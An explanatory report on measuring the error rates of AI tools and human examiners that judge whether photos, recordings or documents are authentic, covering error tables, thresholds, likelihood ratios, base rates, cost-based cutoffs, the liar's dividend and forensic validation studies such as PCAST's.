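# Validating error rates of AI systems that judge whether evidence is authentic

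## What an authenticity verdict is and how its errors are counted

An authenticity verdict is a judgement that an item of evidence, such as a photograph, recording, document or computer log, is genuine, that it is fake, or that there is no way to tell. Human examiners have long given such verdicts, and AI systems now do too. Anyone who plans to rely on an AI system's verdicts needs to know beforehand how often it mistakes fake evidence for genuine and how often it mistakes genuine evidence for fake.

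In a case from January 2026, one AI tool gave all three verdicts on the same picture. The White House had posted on X a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted a picture of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. Reporters uploaded the White House file to Gemini, Google's chatbot, and asked it to check for SynthID, the invisible watermark that Google's AI tools put into their pictures. According to The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026), the first answer was that Google's AI had probably generated or modified the picture. Some hours later, the answer was that the same file was "an authentic photograph". On a third try, within the hour, the answer was that Google's AI had not made the picture and that the tool could not determine whether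 another product had.

Someone had doctored the photograph. The White House did not dispute this, and Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was there, said she had not cried. So the second answer was wrong. The first was right about the alteration, though perhaps by luck, since nobody outside Google could establish whether the file ever held a watermark. The third was inconclusive about whether the photograph was genuine. These three answers do not establish an error rate for Gemini. To measure one, testers would need many items whose origin they know independently (the ground truth), and they would have to decide what "genuine" means.

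### What "authentic" can mean

People use "authentic" for at least three properties: that nobody has altered the item, that it comes from the source it claims, and that it shows what its caption or owner says it shows. Any of these can hold without the others. In April 2026 Scotland's First Minister, John Swinney, posted a photograph of himself with supporters of his party, the SNP, in front of a digital billboard. Some placards had garbled writing and a few bodies ran into each other, so people asked whether the image was AI-generated. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* compared it with agency photographs of the same event, which show a very similar scene with legible placards and a darker billboard. The party said that it had edited the picture quickly to bring out the billboard, and that the people were "100% real". The photograph therefore came from its claimed source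 and showed a real event, but it had been altered. Real footage can also be presented misleadingly, and *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) lists true footage with a deceptive narration as a type of manipulation.

Even "unaltered" is hard to define. A modern phone merges several exposures, often from several lenses, and cleans up the result with neural networks related to those that generate fakes. Keuper and Keuper (2025), in *Deepfakes*, complain that detector research defines "real" as whatever is not fake, and they doubt that this still works when the camera itself computes the image. Von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, count an image as real if a camera captured a physical scene, whatever the phone then did to it, and as fake only if a generative model synthesised its content. That definition seems sensible for news photographs, but it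 would be a poor one for a dispute about whether a car door had a scratch that the phone's software smoothed away.

The choice of definition can reverse a test result. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), a spring 2026 audit for the news-rating company NewsGuard, tested five commercial detectors on 15 authentic pictures related to the Iran war after AI tools had improved the lighting and blurred the background. ScamAI labelled 93% of them AI-generated, while Hive and Sightengine each labelled 27%. ScamAI was right on 14 of the 15 if authentic means unaltered, but wrong on those same 14 if it means that the picture still shows what happened. Hive and Sightengine missed most of the altered pictures under the first definition and did far better than ScamAI under the second. The audit did not test whether a detector would notice a false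 caption.

The same limit applies to the signed records of a file's history that some cameras and editing programs now attach. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that a valid record does not prove the content is true. Trusting the content still depends on trusting whoever signed the record.

### How AI verifiers reach a verdict

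An AI verifier is any AI system that gives authenticity verdicts. The most common kind is the trained detector. Its developers label a collection of images, recordings or texts as genuine or fake, then adjust a neural network until the fakes tend to get high scores and the genuine items low ones. The detector then scores each new item and calls it fake if the score is above a cut-off. Some detectors respond to traces that generators leave when they enlarge an image, and others to how closely a generator can rebuild the image.

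*Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) argues that a good enough generator may reproduce authentic content exactly, in which case the content alone cannot show whether it is authentic. Because of this limit, *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content* (2025) drops the verdict "fake". Its detector either certifies an image as authentic or labels it "plausibly deniable", a category that includes both generated images and genuine ones that a generator can copy too easily.

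A watermark reader addresses a narrower question, whether a picture contains a mark that somebody embedded. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one neural network makes imperceptible changes to a picture after a generator has produced it, and a matching network checks any picture for that pattern. Google's public checking site, which opened in October 2026, covers images from the tools of Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao (Novak, 2026, *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*). For any other image, "no watermark" is an inconclusive verdict on authenticity.

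Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, checked 200 images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 generator and found the watermark in 36. None of the 145 images posted before 25 April 2026 carried it, most likely because OpenAI had not yet begun marking its images.

General-purpose models such as Gemini are the third kind. When such a model is used to assess evidence or another system's output, it is an AI judge. The model receives a picture and a question and generates a written answer. That answer may draw on the picture, on what the model learned in training about the people or places shown, and on the output of tools such as a web search or a watermark reader. The model can fail to relay a tool's output correctly. Gemini's second reply to The Intercept did not mention SynthID, although the reporters had asked for it by name. Schenk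 (2026), in *Warning*, describes Gemini contradicting its own earlier SynthID result for the same video file. When Novak showed Gemini a wholly AI-generated picture of two politicians with a McDonald's mascot, Gemini answered that the mascot had been added to a real photograph. The SynthID reader's error rate therefore cannot be used as the error rate of a chatbot that passes on its results.

### The error table

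Ali also ran several trained detectors on a larger set of 2,000 GPT-Image-2 images collected from X and 2,000 photographs that people uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and early 2014, before such generators existed. Dividing his counts for one detector by four scales them to a set of 1,000 items.

| | Verdict "fake" | Verdict "genuine" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake items | 425 caught | 75 missed fakes | 500 |
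| Genuine items | 84 false "fake" calls | 416 accepted | 500 |
| Total | 509 | 491 | 1,000 |

Two of the cells are errors, and each has its own rate. The rate of false "fake" calls is the share of genuine items that the verifier declares fake, 84 of 500 or 16.8%. The missed-fake rate is the share of fakes that it accepts as genuine, 75 of 500 or 15%. The denominator of each rate is a row total, which is worth checking whenever someone quotes one of these rates. The share of "fake" verdicts that are wrong, 84 of 509, is a different quantity that changes with the base rate, the share of fakes among the items that reach the verifier. The table assumes that the verifier always decides. Inconclusive verdicts would need their own column, and how to count them is disputed.

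Overall accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 841 of 1,000, or 84.1%. That is respectable for a detector trained before GPT-Image-2, but the same detector rejected one genuine photograph in six. Community Forensics, another detector in Ali's test, flagged only one of 2,000 genuine photographs. It also caught only 7.5% of the fakes, so its accuracy was 53.7%, little better than guessing. Ranking by accuracy therefore puts the detector with 336 false "fake" calls (on the full set) far above the one with a single false call. Someone deciding whether to exclude a witness's photograph might well want the opposite order.

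A test set made up mostly of fakes can also hide a high error rate on genuine items. On 900 fakes and 100 genuine items, a verifier that catches 99% of the fakes and flags half of the genuine items as fake is right 941 times in 1,000. F1, a popular alternative to accuracy, has a similar problem because it ignores genuine items that the verifier correctly accepts. In the tests in *REALIS* (2026), the detector Effort ranked second by F1 while flagging 59% of the real images as fake.

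Advertised accuracy deserves the same suspicion. ScamAI advertises 95.3% accuracy on its website, but in NewsGuard's audit its tool called six of 15 untouched photographs AI-generated. With so few photographs, the true rate of this error could be between about 16% and 68%. Even apart from the small sample, the two figures do not necessarily contradict each other.

### Threshold and AUC

A verifier declares an item fake when the item's score is above a threshold. The 84 and the 75 in the table come from one threshold. A higher threshold would reduce the 84 and increase the 75, and a lower one would do the reverse.

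An error rate is close to meaningless without its threshold and an account of how somebody chose it. Von Stryk and Keuper tested a detector called UnivFD on 9,115 smartphone photographs, all of them real by their definition. They set the threshold where the two error rates are equal on a tuning set. With older generated images in the tuning set, UnivFD flagged 0.2% of the photographs. With images from a 2026 detection contest, it flagged 39.1% of the same photographs. At the threshold that produced the lower figure, the detector caught practically none of the modern fakes.

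Researchers often avoid the choice by reporting the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly picked fake scores above a randomly picked genuine item. A value of 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5 means no better than chance. The table gives only a range for the AUC. The 500 fakes and 500 genuine items form 250,000 pairs. In 176,800 of them (425 × 416), the fake scores above the threshold and the genuine item below it, so the order is right. In 6,300 (75 × 84), the positions are reversed, so the order is wrong. The other 66,900 pairs have both items on the same side of the threshold, so ordering them requires the underlying scores. The AUC is therefore between 0.71 and 0.97.

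A detector can have a high AUC and still miss most fakes at its default threshold. One detector in *REALIS* had an AUC of 0.81 but caught only 12% of the fakes, because almost every image, real or generated, scored below the default threshold of 0.5. A high AUC means that a good threshold may exist, but not that anyone can find it before the disputed item arrives. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) reports accuracy at whichever threshold best separates real from generated images in the test set, and for that reason among others does not treat accuracy as a main measure. Someone with one contested photograph can't choose a threshold this way because they have no labelled test set.

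### Likelihood ratio and calibration

The likelihood ratio is more useful to a person weighing a single verdict. It is how many times more probable the verdict is if the item is fake than if it is genuine. For a "fake" verdict in the table, the ratio is 85% divided by 16.8%, or about 5. For a "genuine" verdict, it is 15% divided by 83.2%, or about 0.18, which means the verdict is about five and a half times more probable if the item is genuine. Community Forensics has poor accuracy, but its rare "fake" verdicts have a ratio of 150. That figure is based on only one false call in 2,000, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.28%. At that rate, the ratio would be about 27.

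When a test produces no false calls, the ratio has no finite value, so the calculation should use an upper bound on the rate of false calls. The SynthID check flagged none of 200 genuine photographs, but Ali calculates that its true rate of false calls could still be as high as 1.83%.

Calibration is agreement between the confidence a verifier states and how often it is right. If the detector in the table had attached "90% certain" to each of its 509 "fake" verdicts, it would have been overconfident, at least on a set where half the items are fake, because only 425 of those verdicts (83.5%) were right. A single case cannot show whether a detector is well calibrated. During the Iran war, people circulated a Hive result giving a 96.9% probability that a video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was AI-generated. Blachez and colleagues report that comparison with other footage from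 the same café confirmed the video as authentic, but even a perfectly calibrated detector would be wrong about three times in a hundred at that level of confidence. A perfectly calibrated verifier can also be useless. One that answered "50%" for all 1,000 items in the table would match the share of fakes but would not help distinguish them from the authentic items.

### Words that change meaning between fields

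Detector papers often use "calibration" to mean setting the threshold. The word has that meaning in the title of *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) and in von Stryk and Keuper's work. Here it refers only to stated confidence.

"False positive" is the more dangerous term because its meaning changes between fields. In fingerprint and firearm studies, where an examiner compares two marks, it means the examiner wrongly declared that they came from the same source. In fake detection, it means the detector called a genuine item fake. In a criminal trial, the first error can tie an innocent person to a crime scene, while the second can lead a court to exclude a recording that would have cleared them. For a system that certifies genuine items, a "positive" is naturally a verdict of authentic, so a false positive is a fake judged authentic.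 Where the question is authenticity, the rest of this report replaces "false positive" and "false negative" with two terms that keep the same meaning in all these settings: "false 'fake' call" for a genuine item judged fake, and "missed fake" for a fake judged genuine.

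## How base rates and unequal costs decide what error rate is good enough

The probability that an item is fake depends on the base rate as well as the likelihood ratio. With the same two error rates, a verifier's "fake" verdicts can be nearly always right in one setting and nearly always wrong in another. Even when a verdict is probably right, acting on it may not be justified if a mistake would do enough harm.

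### Bayes' rule in odds form

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds that an item is fake are the probability that it is fake divided by the probability that it is genuine, so one fake in 100 items means odds of 1 to 99. Suppose N items reach a verifier and a share b of them (the base rate) are fake. If the verifier catches a share s of the fakes and wrongly flags a share f of the genuine items, it flags s × b × N fakes and f × (1 − b) × N genuine items. Dividing the flagged fakes by the flagged genuine items gives the odds that a flagged item is fake:

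odds after the verdict = (s / f) × (b / (1 − b))

Here s / f is the likelihood ratio of a "fake" verdict, and b / (1 − b) is the odds before the verdict. By Bayes' rule in odds form, the odds after the verdict equal the likelihood ratio times the odds before it. The same rule applies to a "genuine" verdict, whose likelihood ratio is (1 − s) / (1 − f). Statisticians call the odds before the verdict, or the corresponding probability, the prior. The base rate is a reasonable prior for someone who knows nothing else about the item, and any further knowledge should raise or lower the prior.

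A verifier that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of genuine items has a likelihood ratio of 45 for its "fake" verdicts. If 1% of 10,000 items are fake, it flags 90 of the 100 fakes and 198 of the 9,900 genuine items, so 31% of the 288 flagged items are fake. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by the likelihood ratio gives the same result, since odds of about 0.45 to 1 are a probability of 31%. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates, also with 10,000 items.

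| Base rate | Fakes flagged | Genuine items flagged | Share of flagged items that are fake | Share of accepted items that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 200 | 4% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 2 | 4,500 | 100 | 98% | 9% |

The last column shows the opposite trend. When fakes are rare, a "genuine" verdict is almost certainly right, but mainly because nearly every item is genuine. When half the items are fake, about one in eleven items judged genuine is a forgery.

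The base rate depends on how items get to the verifier. An insurer that checks every photograph its customers send in will have a low base rate. If it checks only the photographs that its staff find odd, the base rate is higher, but the error rates may change too. Suppose the staff pick out pictures with smeared lettering and the verifier responds to the same smears. The staff will then have selected the genuine pictures that the verifier is most likely to wrongly flag, so a 2% error rate measured on ordinary pictures no longer applies. The insurer also can't treat the share of items flagged as the base rate. In the middle row, the verifier flags 2.9% of items although only 1% are fake. Anyone who knows both error rates can correct for this difference.

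### The polygraph calculation

The classic example comes from the US Department of Energy, which screened employees of its nuclear weapons laboratories with the polygraph, a machine that records heart rate, breathing and similar signs while an examiner asks questions. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a National Research Council committee of scientists, considers a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumes an AUC of 0.90, which the committee thought was better than any real polygraph would achieve. With a threshold that catches 8 of the 10 spies, 1,606 employees fail the test, and 1,598 of them are loyal. With a stricter threshold, only 41 employees fail, 39 of them loyal, but 8 of the 10 spies pass.

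The stricter test is right about 99.5% of the employees. Clearing everybody without a test would be right about 99.9% of them.

The National Research Council committee also applied the same hypothetical test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. With the threshold that catches 80% of the guilty, 4,800 suspects fail, and 4,000 of those are guilty. So 83% of the suspects who fail are guilty, compared with 0.5% of the employees who fail. The committee expressed this as the number of innocent people accused for each guilty person caught. This ratio was about 1,000 times higher at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 than at 1 in 2, and over the ranges the committee examined, the base rate affected it more than the test's accuracy or threshold did. The exact figures come from a simple model of how scores are distributed, and the committee warned readers not to take them literally, though it expected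 any credible alternative model to give the same orders of magnitude.

A base rate also needs a definition of what the test is looking for. Among the first 2,000 people in the Energy Department's programme, 85 showed a "significant response" and then admitted some minor infraction. For a test meant to catch spies, these were false alarms, but some representatives of the programme took them as proof of its accuracy. The National Research Council pointed out that if minor infractions count, the programme probably missed a great many among the people who passed, since almost everyone with a security clearance has committed at least one. An AI verifier's developers could do the same thing by counting a phone's automatic sharpening as manipulation only when the detector flags it.

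The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for screening employees. If agencies used it anyway, a failed test should only start a detailed investigation. Doctors also use cheap screening tests this way, but they usually have a more accurate test to follow up with, and the polygraph has none. A better check is available for some disputed pictures but not others. Other footage settled the question of the Netanyahu video, but many disputed recordings have no other footage to compare them with.

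### The cost rule

Whether to act on a verdict depends on what each mistake costs. Let C1 be the cost of a false "fake" call and C2 the cost of a missed fake, and suppose for now that right decisions cost nothing. If p is the probability that the item is fake, given the verdict and everything else, then calling it fake has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1 and accepting it has an expected cost of p × C2. Calling it fake is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C1 is less than p × C2, which rearranges to:

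p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general rule for the cutoff, which also allows correct decisions to have costs or benefits. If both kinds of error are equally costly, the cutoff for calling evidence fake is 50%, as standard learning methods assume. If a false "fake" call is ten times as costly as a missed fake, the cutoff rises to 10/11, or about 91%.

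Combining this with Bayes' rule gives the likelihood ratio that a "fake" verdict needs:

likelihood ratio > (C1 / C2) × ((1 − b) / b)

With costs of ten to one and a 1% base rate, the share of fakes caught must be at least 10 × 99 = 990 times the share of genuine items wrongly flagged. For the verifier in the example, it is 45 times. To reach 990 while catching 90% of fakes, the verifier could wrongly flag at most 0.9/990 of genuine items, about 0.09%, or one in 1,100. The next table gives this limit for other cases, assuming the verifier catches 90% of fakes.

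| Base rate | False "fake" call ten times as costly | Equal costs | Missed fake ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.009% | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 10% | no limit |

An error rate of 2% is more than 200 times too high in one corner of the table and acceptable in several other cells. The "no limit" entry is correct because, at a base rate of 10%, an untested item is already more likely to be fake than the cutoff of 1/11 allows. A decision-maker following the rule would therefore reject everything untested. The verifier is then useful only for its "genuine" verdicts, which lower the probability of a fake to about 1%, so testers should put most of their effort into measuring missed fakes.

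Acting on a verifier that falls short of the limit can be worse than having no verifier. In the earlier example of 10,000 items with 100 fakes, if a missed fake costs 1 unit and a false "fake" call costs 10, accepting everything costs 100 units. Rejecting everything the verifier flags costs 1,990, because it rejects 198 genuine items and still misses 10 fakes. If an investigator can settle each flagged item correctly for 0.2 units, investigating all 288 costs about 58 units, and the 10 missed fakes bring the total to about 68. A verifier whose error rates are too high for automatic rejection can therefore still be useful for selecting items to investigate, provided the investigation is reliable.

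### How many test items it takes

A limit of 0.09% is hard to demonstrate because it takes about 3,300 genuine items without a single false "fake" call. If a verifier's true rate of such calls is r, the probability that it makes none in n independent genuine items is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives r close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n items with no errors, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. This bound reaches 0.09% when n is about 3,300.

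Hive's commercial detector flagged none of 200 genuine photographs in Ali's test and caught 84% of the fakes. With no false positives in 200 photographs, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the false positive rate at 1.5%. Ali's bound is slightly higher, at 1.83%, because it allows a 2.5% chance of being too low instead of 5%. At Ali's bound, the detector's likelihood ratio is about 46. Its true ratio may be far higher, but this test alone is not enough to justify using the detector where the required ratio is 990.

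A test that permits no errors also fails good verifiers. A verifier with a true rate of false calls of 0.05% is well within the limit, but it has only a 19% chance of judging 3,300 items without an error. If it makes one error, it needs about 5,200 items to show that it meets the same limit. A longer test that permits a few errors is fairer, but it requires even more genuine items whose origin the testers know. The testers can estimate the share of fakes caught much less precisely, because if the verifier actually catches 80% instead of 90%, the permitted rate of false calls falls only from 0.091% to 0.081%.

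The formula assumes that the test items are independent and resemble the items that will later be disputed. A tester can extract 3,300 frames from two minutes of video, but together they would count as little more than one independent item.

Requiring several detectors to agree can produce a high likelihood ratio, but it misses more fakes. Ali tested three detectors on 2,000 fakes and 2,000 genuine photographs. Calling an item fake when any one detector flagged it caught 95.7% of the fakes but also flagged 20.7% of the genuine photographs. Requiring two to agree cut the false calls to 1.7% and still caught 69.5% of the fakes, a likelihood ratio of about 42. Requiring all three to agree eliminated the false calls but caught only 6.5% of the fakes. The upper bound for zero errors in 2,000 is 0.18%, so this last result supports a ratio only in the mid-thirties, lower than the estimate for two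 detectors. Ali did not test whether raising a single detector's threshold would have done as well. Multiplying the detectors' separate ratios is not a reliable way to estimate their combined ratio, because it assumes that the detectors err independently.

### Who pays for each mistake

C1 and C2 each stand for losses to several people. When a verifier wrongly calls a claimant's photograph fake, the claimant loses the payout and may face an accusation of fraud. A witness whose real photograph is called fake loses credibility on everything else. The court or employer loses a true record, which benefits anyone the record would have exposed. A missed fake hurts the forger's target and anyone who later relies on the decision.

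The relative harm of the two errors can change within one trial. If a defendant offers a recording that supports an alibi, a false "fake" call may help to convict an innocent person. If the prosecution offers a recording of a confession, a missed fake may do the same. Even if the file format, the verifier and both error rates are identical, the cutoff for calling a recording fake should be high for the defendant's recording and low for the prosecution's, so a detector with one built-in cutoff cannot suit both. Ali criticises detection models for often weighting the risk of a false "fake" call equally with the gain from catching a fake, and burdens of proof in court reflect the view that these are seldom equal.

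The National Research Council recommended counting the harm that errors do to society, including what the wrongly accused person loses. It found that the same mistake can do different amounts of harm. Wrongly failing a job applicant does the agency little harm if others can fill the post, while wrongly failing an established specialist wastes years of training. The harm from missing a spy was the hardest to estimate, since some spies do practically no damage and others do an enormous amount.

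When the party running the verifier has a stake in the result, the threshold should be based on the costs of errors to society as a whole. An insurer bears the full cost of each forged claim it accepts, but when it rejects an honest claim, it keeps the money and most of the loss falls on the customer. If it counted only its own costs, it would choose a threshold that flags far too many honest customers.

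### The liar's dividend

When a detector wrongly calls genuine evidence fake, it can also help people dismiss that evidence. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit people get from dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Such denials become more believable as fakes become common. In 2017, Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his own derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that the recordings were genuine. Someone in his position could now also cite a detector's mistaken verdict.

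Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* reports five survey experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, that tested whether politicians gain support by dismissing real scandals as fake. Participants learned of a real incident in which a politician had made an offensive remark, and some then saw an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake. Among people who had read about the incident, the denial raised support for the politician by about a fifth of a standard deviation compared with silence. In the first experiment, it reduced the share of opponents from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Among people who had watched a video of the incident, only one of four comparisons showed a gain in support.

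These results support a modest version of the worry. Calling something fake worked better than apologising but not reliably better than a plain denial, so some of the dividend may come from denial in general. It is also unclear whether the denials worked by changing beliefs. Three of the experiments found no clear fall in belief, but a fourth, which asked whether the politician "really said" the words, found a fall from 44% to about 36%. The weak result for video is also becoming dated, since the latest of these experiments ran in November 2022, when convincing generated video was rare. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) call the earlier evidence on audiovisual material inconclusive.

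Other experiments tested whether people doubt real videos even when nobody falsely denies them. In two online surveys, telling voters about deepfakes made them disbelieve real and manipulated videos alike, without helping them tell the two apart. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) reports that realistic AI videos disrupted people's confidence in authentic ones in an experiment with 100 participants. None of these experiments measured how much a detector's mistaken verdict adds to a false denial, but they suggest that C1 should include some harm to people unconnected to the disputed item.

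The liar's dividend also lowers the base rate of fakes among disputed recordings. Suppose people dispute 200 recordings a year, half of them fake. With a likelihood ratio of 45, a "fake" verdict is right 98% of the time. If denial becomes common and people dispute another 900 recordings, all genuine, the base rate falls from 50% to 9%. A "fake" verdict is then right only 82% of the time, and the verifier mislabels about 20 genuine recordings a year instead of 2, even though its error rates have not changed. So if an organisation validated its verifier when only well-founded suspicions reached it, and unfounded ones then become common, it should recalculate how often a "fake" verdict is right.

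### Where missed fakes cost more

Verifiers should lean towards doubting evidence when accepting a fake would cost far more than doubting something real. In 2024 a finance employee of the engineering firm Arup authorised a transfer of $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was synthetic. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, treats this as the extreme end of a large category of fraud that also includes phone calls in a relative's cloned voice. Wrongly doubting a colleague on such a call perhaps means a delay and a phone call to a known number. If that costs $100, the cutoff is 100 in 25,000,100, so calling back makes sense whenever the chance of a fake exceeds about one in 250,000. At those stakes the company should confirm every large transfer, so it hardly needs a verifier.

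Card fraud is a less extreme case. In Elkan's example, the bank loses $20 in customer goodwill by refusing a legitimate purchase and gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent one. It loses the full amount by approving a fraudulent purchase and earns 2% by approving a legitimate one. For a $1,000 purchase, the bank should refuse once the probability of fraud exceeds about 4%, even though most of the purchases it refuses at that cutoff may be legitimate.

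But a low cutoff only makes sense if a false alarm does little harm, as when a bank approves a purchase a minute late or a colleague has to ring back. If an insurer sees a 4% chance of forgery, refusing the claim would hurt an honest customer far more than asking for a second photograph. Even minor false alarms become a problem when there are many of them. If a phone company flagged 2% of all genuine calls as cloned voices, its customers would probably soon ignore the warnings, including the correct ones.

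Error rates for these settings are scarce. Raza classified 389 detection papers by the threat they address. Of these, 276 concerned face-swap or talking-head video of public figures, yet there is no documented case of a deepfake video deciding one of the national elections of 2024. Another 111 concerned audio, almost all of it recorded beforehand rather than live on a phone line. Only one paper concerned intimate-image abuse, which Raza counts as the largest harm by number of victims. The authenticity verdict may matter less there, though, because a platform should take down an intimate picture posted without consent whether it is fake or not.

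### Who should set the costs and the prior

The National Research Council called the thresholds of polygraph tests "policy choices" and noted that examiners seemed reluctant to see them that way, perhaps because doing so made the test look less scientific. It thought elected officials or their appointees should decide the trade-off between false positives and false negatives. It saw known drawbacks in leaving the decision to specialists, who keep old policies going after conditions change, put their clients before society, and come to trust their own methods too much.

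Elkan advises machine learning developers to train the classifier on the data as they are, have it produce a probability, and then apply the costs in a separate step. The probability still depends on a base rate, but anyone who knows that rate can replace it with another. Suppose a detector is well calibrated on a test set that is half fake, and it gives an item a 90% probability of being fake, or odds of 9 to 1. For an item from a population with 1% fakes, the odds become 9 × 1/99, a probability of about 8%. A user who relies on the unconverted 90% is badly misled, even though the detector performed as it did in testing. The conversion assumes that the two populations differ only in the share of fakes, so it cannot correct for a test set whose genuine photographs are sharper or older than the disputed ones.

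This is a reason for the verifier to report a likelihood ratio and for the decision-maker to supply the prior and the costs. The decision-maker usually knows things that the evidence file does not contain, such as who had a motive to forge it and whether another witness confirms it. These roles are harder to keep separate with general-purpose models. If an AI judge reads the case file along with a photograph, its answer may already reflect an implausible story or suspicious timing, and a decision-maker who then includes these in the prior counts them twice. Asking the model to judge the photograph alone helps, although it may still recognise the people or the event.

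Decision-makers may not have good priors. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted what he alleged was a recording of Sudan's General al-Burhan, and investigators later found that AI had generated it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found that only 10.3% of comments on such posts raised the use of AI. People generally distrusted the recording, but mostly because the accompanying story clashed with their politics. Public comments are a poor guide to how a judge or an arbitrator would reason, but they show how someone can reach the right verdict from a prior that would have counted just as strongly against a genuine recording.

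One safeguard is to write down how much worse one error is than the other, and a range for the prior, before anyone sees the verdict. The range can be wide. The National Research Council accepted that nobody ever knows the true base rate in screening, and recommended checking whether a decision survives when the uncertain numbers vary. One way to check is to use the cost rule to find the prior at which the decision changes. If the likelihood ratio is 45 and a false "fake" call is ten times as bad as a missed fake, a "fake" verdict justifies rejecting an item only if the prior odds are above 10/45, which is a probability of about 18%. The parties to a dispute can therefore disagree about whether the prior is 1% or 5% without affecting the decision, because the item stays in at either value.

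## What controlled tests of forensic examiners found

Bayes' rule and the cost rule both require error rates, which have to come from tests. Courts relied on fingerprints for about a century before anyone ran a large study of how often examiners were right, and in the meantime some experts made extraordinary claims. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit told a court that the bureau made one error in 11 million cases, on the grounds that it had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) pointed out in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) that the witness had assumed every mistake had come to light. Casework usually has no answer key, so an examiner who wrongly matches two prints may never find out.

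DNA analysis later showed whether forensic examiners had been right in some old cases. By 2016 it had helped exonerate 342 people, many of whom juries had convicted partly on faulty forensic testimony. In 2002 FBI scientists used DNA to recheck 80 pairs of hairs that the FBI laboratory had found indistinguishable under the microscope. In 9 of the 80 pairs (11%), the hairs came from different people.

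In a 2009 survey of the forensic sciences, the National Research Council concluded that much forensic evidence, including bitemark and firearm comparisons, reached trials "without any meaningful scientific validation". In 2015 President Obama asked his science advisory council, PCAST, what else scientists could do about the problem, and it responded with its 2016 report.

### Foundational validity and validity as applied

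PCAST considers a method foundationally valid if studies have shown that it can work in general. The method must be repeatable (the same examiner gets the same result again), reproducible (different examiners get the same result) and accurate, all at measured levels that suit the intended use. Validity as applied concerns the individual case. The examiner must have shown in tests that they can use the method reliably, must have done so in this case, and must not claim more certainty than the studies support. Even a sound method can produce errors in practice. Two unrelated people are extremely unlikely to share a full DNA profile, but a technician can swap two samples, and PCAST thought such human errors might be hundreds of times more common than chance matches.

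The way to establish foundational validity depends on the method. If every step follows a precise rule, as in simple DNA analysis, researchers can test each step separately. Fingerprint and firearm examiners rely on judgement, so PCAST required black-box studies, in which many examiners compare many pairs of known origin and researchers count the wrong answers without asking how the examiners reached them. An examiner can make a false match, by saying that two items from different sources came from the same source, or a false exclusion, by saying that two items from the same source came from different sources.

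PCAST wanted these studies to use many examiners and many samples as poor in quality as those in real cases. It said that nobody in contact with the examiners should know the answers, and that the researchers should fix the design and analysis in advance, have no stake in the outcome and publish their data. Separate groups should then reach similar results. PCAST also said that experts who report a false-match rate to a jury should include the upper 95% bound.

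In a closed-set study, the true source of every questioned item is among the candidates, so an examiner can succeed by choosing the closest one without deciding whether it is close enough to be a match. PCAST found that this design fault had caused closed-set firearms studies to underestimate the false-match rate by more than a hundredfold.

PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison by these standards, though it thought the false-match rate would surprise many jurors. It identified only one properly designed firearms study and wanted at least one more. That study found a false-match rate of 1 in 66, with an upper bound of 1 in 46. Bitemark analysis had the worst results, with false-match rates typically above 10%, and examiners could not even agree on whether an injury was a human bite.

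### The fingerprint studies

PCAST accepted fingerprint analysis largely because of an FBI-sponsored study, *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011). It tested 169 examiners, with a median of ten years' experience, on latent prints, the partial and often smudged marks that fingers leave by accident. Each examiner received about 100 pairs, each a latent print and a reference print, from a pool of 744. They first decided whether the latent print was good enough to use. If it was, they judged whether the two prints came from the same finger or different fingers, or called the comparison inconclusive. In 520 of the pairs, both prints came from the same finger. To make the other 224 difficult, the researchers searched an FBI database of 58 million people for similar prints.

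In an FBI-sponsored study, fingerprint examiners made 6 false matches in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a rate of about 0.15%, which the study rounds to 0.1%. PCAST, which leaves out inconclusive answers, put the rate at 1 in 604, with an upper bound of 1 in 306. It also cited a study by another crime laboratory that found a rate of 1 in 24. False exclusions were far more common in the FBI-sponsored study, at 7.5% of same-finger comparisons. Five examiners made a false match, while 85% made at least one false exclusion. Yet 65% of participants said they were unaware of ever having wrongly excluded a print after their training.

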